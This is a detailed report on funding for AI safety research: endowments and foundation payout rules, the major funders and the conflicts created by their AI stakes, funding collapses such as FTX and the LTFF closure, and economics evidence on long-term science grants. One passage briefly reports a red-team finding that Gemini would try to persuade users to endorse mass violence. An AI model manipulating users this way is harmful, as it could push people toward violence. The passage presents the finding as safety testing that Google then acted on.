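An institute that lives on its own endowment can easily fail the public support test and become a private foundation, because investment income counts towards a charity's total support but not its public support. It can usually qualify as an operating foundation, which spends its money mainly on its own programmes. The main test requires it to spend on that work at least 85% of its income or of the 5% figure, whichever is lower. Income for this test excludes long-term capital gains. With a $30m endowment, the model group would pass by spending $1.2m if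 that income was no more than about $1.4m. It would also have to pass one of three further tests, the most natural of which requires it to spend about $985,000.

Public charities and donor-advised funds have no general 5% payout rule. This matters for AI safety because the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is not a private foundation.

### Where the large funders fit

Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is a spend-down funder. In an interview with Stanford University's philanthropy centre, Stanford PACS, titled *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna says that she and Dustin Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate". Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) says they aim to give away as much as they can, as quickly as they can. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Coefficient funds, reports that Good Ventures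 wants to spend its assets faster.

How long the money will last depends on the size of the couple's fortune, which is unclear. Fortune's headline puts it at $20bn, but the article puts Moskovitz's wealth at $10bn. Good Ventures supplied roughly $800m of Coefficient's giving in 2025. At a 4% real return, $20bn could sustain that level of giving indefinitely, while $10bn would last about 18 years.

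Spending has since risen sharply. As well as more than $1bn for AI safety, Coefficient committed $1bn to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, up from the $175m it had planned. If Good Ventures paid out $2bn a year, $20bn would last 13 years and $10bn less than six. These are rough estimates, because other donors will cover part of the total and some commitments are for later years. But a group starting a ten-year project now can't assume its largest potential funder will still be giving at this rate when the project ends.

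Coefficient researches causes, recommends grants and increasingly advises other donors, but it isn't an endowed foundation. A grantee deals with Coefficient's staff because Good Ventures has none, but the grantee's long-term prospects depend mostly on decisions by Moskovitz and Tuna.

The OpenAI Foundation is far wealthier but has much less cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2bn and rights to another $26.8bn of shares. It started that year with about $14m and awarded about $41m in grants.

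If the 5% rule applied, the Foundation would have to distribute more than $8bn a year. It currently plans to commit at least $1bn over about a year, or 0.6% of its assets, and Manifund cites an estimate that it had paid out nearly $200m by late September. The low rate is partly excusable because the Foundation received most of this wealth only in October 2025 and is still hiring. It also can't pay researchers in OpenAI shares, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of the valuation exists only on paper.

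The Foundation could keep making grants even if OpenAI's share price fell. If the Foundation lost 80% of its wealth, it would still have about $33bn, and $1bn a year would be 3% of that. The more immediate constraints are how many shares the Foundation can sell and how much of the money its leaders choose to spend on AI safety.

The other four funders in this group are harder to classify:

- Macroscopic seems to have substantial capital, since it plans to give up to $100m in 2026 without seeking donations. It also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest. It hasn't published a payout rate, so it may be preserving its capital or spending it down.
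- The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, began with a $15m commitment from the organisation now called Macroscopic. People sometimes call this an endowment, but at a 4% payout $15m would provide only $600,000 a year.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risks and also makes grants, received cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. This makes it the closest of the six to an organisation with its own endowment, though it could decide to spend the money down. Its 2025 grants came to only $7.08m, of which three recipients received about three-quarters.
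- Schmidt Sciences relies on Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Its AI safety budget depends on living donors who can change their minds, and it has published no separate endowment for this work.

The term "endowed foundation" is therefore wrong for Coefficient and Good Ventures and misleading for the OpenAI Foundation, and it has not been shown to fit Macroscopic or Schmidt Sciences. None of the six organizations has promised permanent income to an independent AI safety group.

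### The longest grants on offer

Several of the largest recent grants cover more than one year. The last column shows the endowment that would provide the same annual income at a 4% payout.

| Recipient | Grant from Coefficient | Length | Average per year | Equivalent endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | More than $70m | 2 years | $35m | $875m |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | $22.7m | $567m |
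| BlueDot Impact | $25.6m | 3 years | $8.5m | $213m |

Endowing groups of this size would use up a large part of even Good Ventures' fortune, but endowing small ones would take far less. With the money from Redwood's two-year grant, Coefficient could have permanently endowed two groups that cost $1.2m a year and still had $10m left. It presumably expects Redwood to do more good with the money in the next two years, and it may well be right if powerful AI systems arrive soon.

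Larger grants can also make a group's position more fragile. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with a grant worth more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. If Coefficient doesn't renew in three years, Epoch will have to replace about $23m a year or let many of its new staff go. The same money spread over twice as many years would have paid for less growth but let Epoch plan further ahead.

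In September, Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. That is the budget for the whole fund, and GTR hasn't published the length or size of individual grants. The money would support about six groups costing €1.2m a year each if spread over seven years, or about fourteen if spread over three. The fund says its support can extend to building an organisation over several years, which makes it one of the more promising options for a new long-term project.

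All of these published terms are shorter than five years, the earliest that outsiders might be able to judge long-horizon research. A group with a three-year grant would probably start preparing its renewal after two years.

Large funders can decide quickly. Coefficient now requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal. It approved $10m for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. That is nearly as fast as a regrant, for an amount several hundred times larger than the usual regrant, but a Fields medallist is not a typical applicant.

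### Who can apply

For an ordinary group, finding an open door is more difficult. The table gives the position on 1 November 2026, as compiled by Manifund.

| Funder | How an AI safety group can apply |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Open calls for training, events and other capacity building; a general form for related work; Project Tailwind for founders |
| OpenAI Foundation | No application route for AI safety |
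| Macroscopic | By email, but it doesn't respond to most proposals |
| Schmidt Sciences | No open AI safety call |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Its joint call with Schmidt Sciences and others closed in August |
| Future of Life Institute | Only a programme for people who make media about AI safety |
| Astralis Foundation | No unsolicited requests, though groups can email ideas |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Applications at any time, with a proposal of one to three pages and a CV |

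Project Tailwind is the most ambitious of these. It offers $200,000 to $2m to start an organisation, $2m to $20m for the next stage, and $20m to $200m or more for expansion. The programme is for founders of new organisations, so a small theory group in its eighth year would probably have to approach Coefficient some other way.

GTR accepts applications from young organisations and from individuals at any career stage, in any country. It aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call. For a group without contacts among grantmakers, GTR may be a better place to start than most of the richer funders above it in the table.

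An open call doesn't guarantee a prompt answer. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce decisions from two AI safety calls in summer 2026 but had named no winners by November. The joint call on multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when several AI systems interact) offered awards of up to $1m for one or two years, so even successful applicants would soon have to look for more money.

### Funders' stakes in AI companies

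FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini and found that it would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused a direct request to do so. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has since given FAR.AI $500,000 for more work on manipulation. This illustrates why a safety group's funder should be comfortable with findings that embarrass a large AI company.

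The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest in funding independent safety research, because it controls OpenAI and its wealth comes almost entirely from the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor presents this dependence as an advantage, since OpenAI's success gives the Foundation more to spend on charity. But a group that showed one of OpenAI's models to be unsafe could reduce the value of its own funder's assets. The Foundation might support the group anyway, because its mission is to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity, but applicants have reason to wonder whether it would.

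Some nonprofit leaders doubt that the Foundation has any independence from the company. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. The Foundation could address much of this doubt by publishing its AI safety grants and awarding some to groups that criticise OpenAI.

Other funders have had stakes in AI companies too. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, announced in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). People connected to four of the field's main funding sources therefore backed the same company before it had a product, though they may have sold or given away some of their shares since.

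The next wave of donations may have even closer ties to AI companies. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate of $370bn in new philanthropic assets, mainly from the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. At a 5% payout, that would provide $18.5bn a year, ten times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Anthropic's co-founders have made pledges without setting a date or committing the money to AI safety.

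These donors can influence research without interfering in it. If a group receives half its budget from people who hold Anthropic shares, its director knows that a paper critical of the company could offend them and reduce their wealth, even if nobody ever asks the group to drop it. The group could protect itself by taking the money as a single gift in advance, so that donors could not withhold it if they disliked the findings.

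Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity. Since October 2026, its standard practice has been to donate the equity immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). If Coefficient put $20m into a company and the shares later became worth $100m, AMF would receive the whole gain, so Coefficient would not profit from recommending policies that helped the company.

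This is a real safeguard. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to Manifund. But any profits go to malaria prevention, so they can't fund more AI safety research. The safeguard also covers only the companies in which Coefficient invests. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, so its future donors may have much larger stakes in AI than any it has given away.

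Astralis avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. A group that investigates AI companies can cite this policy if someone questions its independence. But the policy also rules out much of the expected new money, and if more funders adopted it, safety groups could end up with less funding, though with fewer conflicts of interest. The policy makes most sense for work such as company oversight, where even the suspicion of influence could make the results useless. A mathematician working on a general theory of learning has less reason to turn down a gift from an Anthropic employee.

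### Giving now or preserving capital

The case for preserving capital, often called patient philanthropy, begins with compound growth. The economist Philip Trammell developed its best-known version. Most people prefer to have money sooner, so investors who are willing to wait earn a return. A donor who cares as much about people in the future as about people today can earn that return and do more good later. At a 4% real return, $1m grows to $1.48m after ten years and $7.1m after fifty.

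Donors may also learn to give better over time. When Coefficient's staff began funding AI safety in 2015, they had to guess what advanced AI systems would look like. Funders can now see which problems occur in real systems, and they will know more in another ten years. A funder with money in reserve could rescue good groups if a crash in AI stocks wiped out other donors. That reserve would be particularly valuable to long-horizon research, which can't simply stop for three years and restart.

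Waiting has an obvious risk if advanced AI arrives first. The trade-off for one year is roughly

value of $1 kept for a year = (1 + *r*) × (1 + *k*) × (1 − *h*),

where *r* is the real return, *k* is how much better the donor's grants become, and *h* is the chance during the year that AI progress makes the money too late to help. If the result is above $1, waiting is better.

| Real return | Improvement in grants | Waiting is better if the yearly chance of being too late is below |
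|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 3.8% |
| 4% | 5% a year | 8.4% |
| 30% | None | 23% |

Suppose a donor sees a 50% chance that the money will be too late within five years, or about 13% a year. With a 4% return and no improvement in grants, $1 kept for five years is worth 61 cents. If the donor instead expects a 50% chance within 25 years, the risk is 2.7% a year and waiting is slightly better. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when transformative AI will arrive.

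Coefficient's leaders think it could be within the next few years. They also favour spending now because they expect a wave of new donations, and organisations need time to hire staff and make plans before they can use much larger sums well. Coefficient therefore argues that resources are worth more today than in two years. In the formula, this would make *k* negative, because the best opportunities would already have funding by the time the patient donor was ready.

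Founders Pledge similarly argues that if a government closed an institution such as the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilding it would cost far more than defending it now. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly to defend the institute while its political support was weak. Founders Pledge set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021, so it isn't opposed to waiting in general, but it evidently thinks some opportunities can't wait.

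Tuna gives an example from outside AI. In 2019, Coefficient's staff identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund, but they waited, partly for more data. Tuna now regrets the delay because lead harms children irreversibly. Better information was worth having, but it could not help children exposed in the meantime.

The strongest reply from the patient side is that timelines are uncertain. Coefficient acknowledges this. It thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer, and only one of its AI teams plans specifically for short timelines. If the money runs out early and powerful AI arrives in 2045, research groups could be without their main funder in the late 2030s. Some problems, such as how to govern transformative AI, may also need money after it arrives, so the formula probably overstates the downside of waiting.

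Donors who own AI stock have another argument for keeping it. Their shares are likely to rise most if AI progress is fast, which may be when safety work is most urgent. Some philanthropists call this strategy mission hedging. It works less well if AI companies lose value because of competition or high costs while their systems keep getting more dangerous. It also gives the donor, who should therefore be especially careful about independence, a financial interest in the companies that safety researchers need to examine.

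On current evidence, the case for spending most AI safety money soon seems stronger. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, and a 4% return does little to make up for even a moderate chance of being too late. But a funder can spend its capital quickly and still support long-term research. Good Ventures could give a theory group $9.7m now, and the group could invest the money and draw $1.2m a year for ten years. Moskovitz and Tuna would still be spending down their fortune, and the researchers would not need Good Ventures to exist in 2036.

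The main drawback is that the funder can't easily stop paying if the research fails in the third year. A contract could help by requiring an outside review after five years and requiring the group to give any unspent money to another charity if it closes. The group would also carry the investment risk. If the $9.7m fell by 30% at the start, it would pay for about six and a half years of work, so the researchers would be wise to keep what they need for the first few years in cash or short-term bonds.

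## When a funding source stops

A group can lose its funding because the donor's money disappears, because the people who run a fund leave, or because a funder with plenty of money changes its mind. All three have happened in AI safety since 2022.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the FTX Future Fund was one of the largest sources of money for AI safety. By September it had made about $160m of grants and investments across AI safety, biosecurity and other subjects. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported that a trading firm with the same owner as FTX held much of its wealth in a token FTX had created. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees had at most nine days' warning, and few would have realised from the CoinDesk story that their salaries were at risk.

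The staff warned in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, but they did not say how much would go unpaid. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant had little recourse, since anyone with a claim on FTX had to join a very long queue of creditors.

Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments from the two years before a bankruptcy, which can include gifts that a company made while insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. In December 2022, FTX's new managers asked everyone who had received donations to return them, and reserved the right to sue. A year later, Effective Ventures, then the legal home of EA Funds and several other projects, agreed to pay the estate $26.8m, equal to everything it had received from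 FTX and the Future Fund in 2022. The Alignment Research Center chose to give up $1.25m. In October 2023, the estate went to court for information about $6.5m that had gone to the Center for AI Safety.

Such claims can hurt a group more than an unpaid grant. Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and has $900,000 in the bank, after receiving $600,000 from one funder in the past year. The group can operate for nine months if that funder doesn't renew, but only three if a bankruptcy estate recovers the $600,000. Once a claim looks likely, the group can't safely spend the disputed money and has to scale back its plans.

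Some emergency money arrived. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding, and SFF pointed them to its speculation grants. But just when grantees most needed replacement funding, Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, also paused most of its new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it assessed the situation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose sharply afterwards. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* list $18.1m for the two 2022 rounds and $42.3m for the two in 2023. Another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised $9.6m of the 2023 total. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. Although the field recovered a good deal of money, grantees who had lost FTX funding had to compete for new grants, and they were not necessarily the applicants the 2023 evaluators liked best.

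In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) suspects that the field may be back in a period of freewheeling regranting like 2022. Young evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons and wants to know which mistakes to avoid this time. The most obvious similarity is that the present donors depend on AI companies. One of the people Chen consulted reported that Claude gave a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would lose 80% of their value within two years, and that person would have guessed higher. Such a crash would probably harm grantees less than FTX's collapse did. An ordinary fall in share prices gives nobody a right to reclaim old grants, and a donor who has lost 80% of a large fortune can still honour existing commitments.

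### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made small grants since 2017, closed with money still in its account. EA Funds reports that it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m in total, or about $42,000 each on average. Many were the first grant a researcher or organisation had received.

According to Manifund, the fund gave $5–6m a year in 100–200 grants through 2024. Its public database shows only $1.2m in 20 grants for 2025. The database may be missing some grants, because it lists $0.69m for 2026 while EA Funds' chart shows $1.52m. But even if the fund gave twice the listed amount in 2025, its giving fell by more than half.

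The managers announced the closure in August 2026, when the fund had about $3.7m left. That was three times its recorded grants for 2025, so a lack of money can't have been the main constraint by then.

The outgoing lead manager's explanation was mostly about staffing. The LTFF relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives on research, policy or running organisations, and who were expected to judge such work better than full-time grantmakers would. But processing large numbers of small grants takes dedicated staff, and the managers had come to think their other work was more valuable. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

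The managers were also frustrated by legal limits. Some of the grants they most wanted to make were to individuals, companies or work close to policy, which created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds. The lead manager had begun to rule out grants that would be difficult for the charity to handle. The manager thought the charity's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. The managers could have passed the fund to a new team, but felt that donors had trusted particular people's judgement and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

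Applicants had little formal notice, though anyone watching the grant database would have seen the decline long before August. The fund's last narrative report on its grants covers the period to March 2024. The fund moved live applications into the first round of Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them. It planned to spend most of $2.8m in that round, and Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on that money.

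The remaining money, about $0.9m, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and accepts applications at any time. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects few above $300,000. It won't fund biosecurity or nuclear projects unless they involve AI, so some researchers who could have applied to the LTFF have lost an option. Its stated response time is six to eight weeks, but its application form currently has a warning about longer waits. By 1 November the fund had not published any of its grants, and its first quarterly report was due before the end of the year.

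Other funders now make far more small grants than the LTFF ever did. BlueDot's programmes alone had made well over 1,000 by November 2026, almost all of them that year. BlueDot's 27 earlier grants totalled only about $12,000, so they did little to fill the gap when the LTFF slowed down in 2025. The people worst affected were probably those who needed $30,000 that year, before the replacements were ready. They could still try Manifund or SFF, but the LTFF had been one of the few places where a stranger could ask for a small grant at any time.

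The LTFF was also less separate from other funders than its name suggested. In their report *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote that the fund had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. The 18 grants in that report totaled $982,469. A researcher with grants from both the LTFF and SFF could therefore have depended on Tallinn for part of each.

### SFF's 2026 round

SFF did not run short of money in 2026. In its main round, it recommended more than twice the highest amount it had forecast, partly because Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder.

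| Part of the main round | Forecast | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom track | $2–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness track | $2–4m | $8.02m |
| Averaged evaluator | No separate forecast | $10.40m |
| Total | $14–28m | $63.13m |

SFF exceeded its forecast in seven of the eleven rounds it lists from 2019 to 2024 and fell below it in none. This is reassuring about SFF as a whole but of little help to a single applicant. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the 2026 round explains that SFF settles the total budget and its division among evaluators only at the very end, so even the evaluators have little idea how much any group will receive. The freedom track directed almost half of the money, which few applicants probably expected in April.

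Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF announced its recommendations on 30 September. A group that applied with enough money for six months would have had about three weeks' left when it heard the result, and would still have been waiting for payment. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, argues that SFF's evaluators pay too little attention to runway, partly because the software doesn't make it prominent. SFF replied that its Speculators had approved more than $8m of faster grants in April and May. Those will have helped the groups that received large ones, but speculation grants have often been too small to cover a five-month wait.

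Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, can refuse to arrange a grant even after evaluators have chosen it, if it believes the risks outweigh the benefits. The Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC sought outside opinions on disputed proposals. Nine organisations took part, including FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. SFC asked them to review 30–35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain.

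SFC says these opinions are not binding, but its early messages to Speculators and evaluators described a panel that could approve or veto grants. SFC blames internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. In an update on 9 September that Manifund quotes, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays in grant decisions. Ashkie also said SFC had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. According to the update, SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI.

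Ashkie did not say how many applications this affected. A second evaluator endorsed the criticism in *SFF is very suboptimal* but did not write about the most serious concern because SFF had asked for time to settle its policy.

It is reasonable for SFC to keep some power to refuse grants, because a company that arranges grants shares responsibility for their effects, and outside groups may know about dangers that a busy evaluator has missed. But the panel's members work in the same field as the applicants and may compete with them for money. SFC keeps each member organisation's opinions confidential so that members can speak freely, but this also prevents a rejected applicant from finding out whether a rival objected. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption, so a group doing controversial work may be refused a grant even after convincing an evaluator and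 a funder.

A funder can also withdraw a recommendation after announcing it. On 3 October, three days after announcing it, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. According to the statement quoted by Manifund, SFF learned of public statements by Wentworth after the announcement and found them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the recommendation, although SFF had already paid an earlier speculation grant. Any group that hires staff because of a recommendation, before it has a signed agreement or a payment, risks not receiving the money.

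### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has come close to closing, even though it has never depended on one large funder. In the camp, newcomers work online in small teams on research projects for three months. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates it with Robert Kralisch, writes that the organisers had little money in some years and suddenly received a large grant or many donations in others.

Ellen says the third and fourth editions ran on a shoestring budget and thinks they were the camp's worst, though burnout and the pandemic also contributed. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from another funder. Two years later it was asking the public for enough money to hold its tenth edition, and the organisers had to ask Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks to avoid cancelling. The appeal eventually raised about $60,000, half of it from two gifts of $15,000. The camp found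 enough to pay the organisers for both past work and the new edition only some months later.

That edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. For the next one, AI Safety Camp published a list of options for smaller programmes, assuming it would have about $21,000 left over from earlier camps.

| Amount raised | What the camp would run |
|---|---|
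| $15,000 | No full edition, but support for 10 projects, with $18,000 for each of two organisers |
| $40,000 | 25 projects, with $30,500 for each of two organisers |
| $70,000 | 35 projects, with a third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 projects, with stipends for those who need them |

Ellen's Manifund account shows about $45,000 in donations for the camp's eleventh edition, 71% of it from two donors. On that money alone, the camp could run its $40,000 programme but not hire a third organiser. If either large donor had not given, it would have fallen short of $40,000.

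The organisers argued that keeping the camp running through years of low funding would cost less than rebuilding it after they had taken other jobs. They had a point, since one experienced organiser, Linda, had already stepped back. In an exchange with Ellen, Austin Chen wondered whether organisers were leaving for lack of funding and their departures were in turn deterring funders.

Another reason Chen gave for hesitating was that some of the camp's projects campaign to stop or pause AI development. The 2024 programme had about five such projects and about 25 others. When a commenter suggested letting donors support only the research, an organiser replied that earmarking would be a burden and could cause internal conflict. The camp later accepted earmarked gifts of $5,000 or more. The first, totalling $15,000 from two donors, were for the stop and pause projects. A group short of money may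 find it hard to insist on general support.

AI Safety Camp had to raise donations for its twelfth edition to unlock SFF's $110,000 matching pledge. Its page on the donation site Every.org showed $20,000 from three donors, and a $40,000 gift then came through Manifund. Together these would account for the $60,000 of the match that the camp had already used when it appealed for the remaining $50,000 before the 31 March 2026 deadline. By then its basic budget was $126,000, and it wanted $180,000 to plan further ahead.

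The match made each gift more valuable, but four donors still gave nearly all the money the camp needed to claim it. Meanwhile, projects that began at the camp had received $1.4m in grants, by the organisers' count. Funders were more willing to pay for promising projects that came out of the camp than to keep the camp running.

### Are endowed funders safer?

An endowed foundation is much less likely than FTX to run out of money in two weeks, but it can still decide to leave a field. The MacArthur Foundation, whose endowment is worth several billion dollars, had funded work on nuclear security for decades and supplied a large share of the field's philanthropic money. In 2021 it announced that it would end this funding, after an outside evaluation found no clear path to its goal of reducing the world's stocks of material for nuclear weapons.

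MacArthur gave its grantees far more notice than FTX had. It made final grants to help them adjust and planned to finish by the end of 2023, so they had about two years to find other support. That was decent treatment, but it didn't give them another donor of the same size. Longview Philanthropy's fund for nuclear weapons policy has since brought in some new money, but a think tank that had lost a third of its budget could not count on receiving any of it. MacArthur ended its support because it had concluded, perhaps correctly, that its strategy was not working, and not because its capital was ever in danger.

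AI safety has its own, smaller examples. Despite its large cryptocurrency gift, the Future of Life Institute is taking no applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems never to have happened, and the figure is no longer on the fund's website.

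Rich funders can also lose staff. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor and was late with the decisions it had promised for the summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but an applicant who had dealt mainly with him would have had to start again with someone else.

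Sometimes a fund loses its administrator but keeps its money. The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10m from AI companies and philanthropists. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum, the AI companies' industry body, took over and named new grantees that December. The fund could continue because it still had its money, much as a project can survive its fiscal host's closure if the host has kept the project's money safe. The fund has announced no grantees since December 2025 and now seems to be spending what is left.

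A planned closure can be easier for grantees than a sudden change of mind. Civil Society's *Grantmaker to continue operating after £11m funding boost* (2026) describes Gower Street, a British family foundation that had intended to spend its last £8m or so and close in 2030, which gave its grantees years to prepare. A larger foundation has since given it about £11m to spend by 2031, but only in the UK. Gower Street is still looking for new money for its work in Ghana. Even new funding can favour some of a funder's grantees over others, because the new donor has its own priorities.

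An endowment would therefore have prevented only one of the interruptions described above. With safely invested capital, the Future Fund could have kept its promises in 2022. The LTFF would still have lost its managers, and SFF would still have withdrawn a grant. AI Safety Camp would have been more secure with capital of its own, but an endowed funder could have turned it down every year.

Money paid in advance protects a group against a change in the funder's staff or strategy, as long as the grant agreement doesn't let the funder take the money back. It doesn't fully protect against a donor's bankruptcy, as the FTX claims showed. To guard against that, a group needs another donor whose wealth comes from a different source.

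Funders who can't pay everything in advance could promise a long notice period instead. Suppose a foundation gives a group $1.2m a year on a three-year agreement and adds a new third year every January. If it decides to end its support, it stops adding years, and the group still has at least two years of funding left. The foundation would then owe about $2.4m, whereas endowing the group would take $30m. The agreement would have to be a contract with the foundation itself, so that it stayed in force after the programme officer who arranged it had left.

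## What research on science funding shows

A funder that pays for ten years in advance gives up most of its power to end the funding, which is worthwhile only if secure money leads to better research. Economists have studied whether it does mainly in university science. Their evidence gives some support to long, flexible funding, but it shows the effect of a whole package of support more clearly than the effect of extra years alone.

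### Manso's model of innovation

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods. In each period, the researcher can use a conventional method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance is uncertain. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but if it succeeds, the researcher learns that it is better than the old one and can use it again.

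For example, say the conventional method works half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always works, and otherwise it never does. A researcher who tries it can go back to the conventional method after a failure. The expected number of successes is:

- Conventional method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0
- New method first: (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1

The new method is therefore the better choice, even though it will probably fail in the first period. With these numbers, it is worth trying if its chance of being sound is above one-third. Over ten periods the threshold drops to about 9%, because a researcher who finds that the method is sound can use it nine more times.

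A funder can discourage this experiment. If it renews the grant only after an early success, the researcher has a 50% chance of renewal with the conventional method and 40% with the new one. If the funder guarantees both periods and judges only the results of the second, the chance of a good result is 50% with the conventional method and 70% for a researcher who tries the new one first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, whom evaluators score within months, are closer to the researcher who needs an early success.

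Manso found that the best payment scheme for encouraging experiments rewards later success heavily but doesn't reward early success alone. If the new approach is very risky, the best scheme may even pay for early failure. The funder also has to commit to the terms in advance, because a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes fails to motivate any experimenting.

In Manso's model, it can be best to stop funding after an early failure if idleness is a bigger danger than excessive caution, because the threat of losing the money discourages researchers from doing nothing.

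In Manso's model, the researcher's wages depend on results, whereas a grant pays in advance. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser suggest in *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024) that a funder could imitate such wages by making future grants depend on past performance. A more serious difficulty for long-horizon research is that the researcher in Manso's model knows after one period whether the new method worked, while researchers two years into a ten-year theory project may not know whether theirs is working.

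### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, initially appointed most of the scientists in the sample for five years and let them change direction freely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, paid for specified projects, usually for three to five years.

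The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) was more lenient at the first review than at the second, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent achievements had little effect on the first decision but did affect the second. Scientists whose appointments ended received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

HHMI chooses exceptional scientists, so the average NIH grantee would have been a poor comparison. The economists started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as sex, career stage, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and record of highly cited papers. They then gave more weight to prizewinners who closely resembled the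 HHMI scientists. Removing people with no good counterpart left 417 scientists, 69 of them from HHMI.

| Type of paper | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Ranked lower on citations than any of the scientist's earlier papers | +35% |

The first three estimates compare changes in output before and after appointment. The last simply compares the groups, so it is less reliable. More big successes and more flops are consistent with scientists taking larger risks. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their old subjects, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers.

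The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder comparing the groups at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

Selection could explain part of the result. HHMI scientists' output was already unusually high just before their appointments, and the judges may have recognised people who were about to do their best work anyway. Statistical matching can't adjust for what the judges correctly sensed but the data don't record. The extra flops count against the idea that HHMI simply picked better scientists, but they would also appear if the judges were good at spotting risk-takers.

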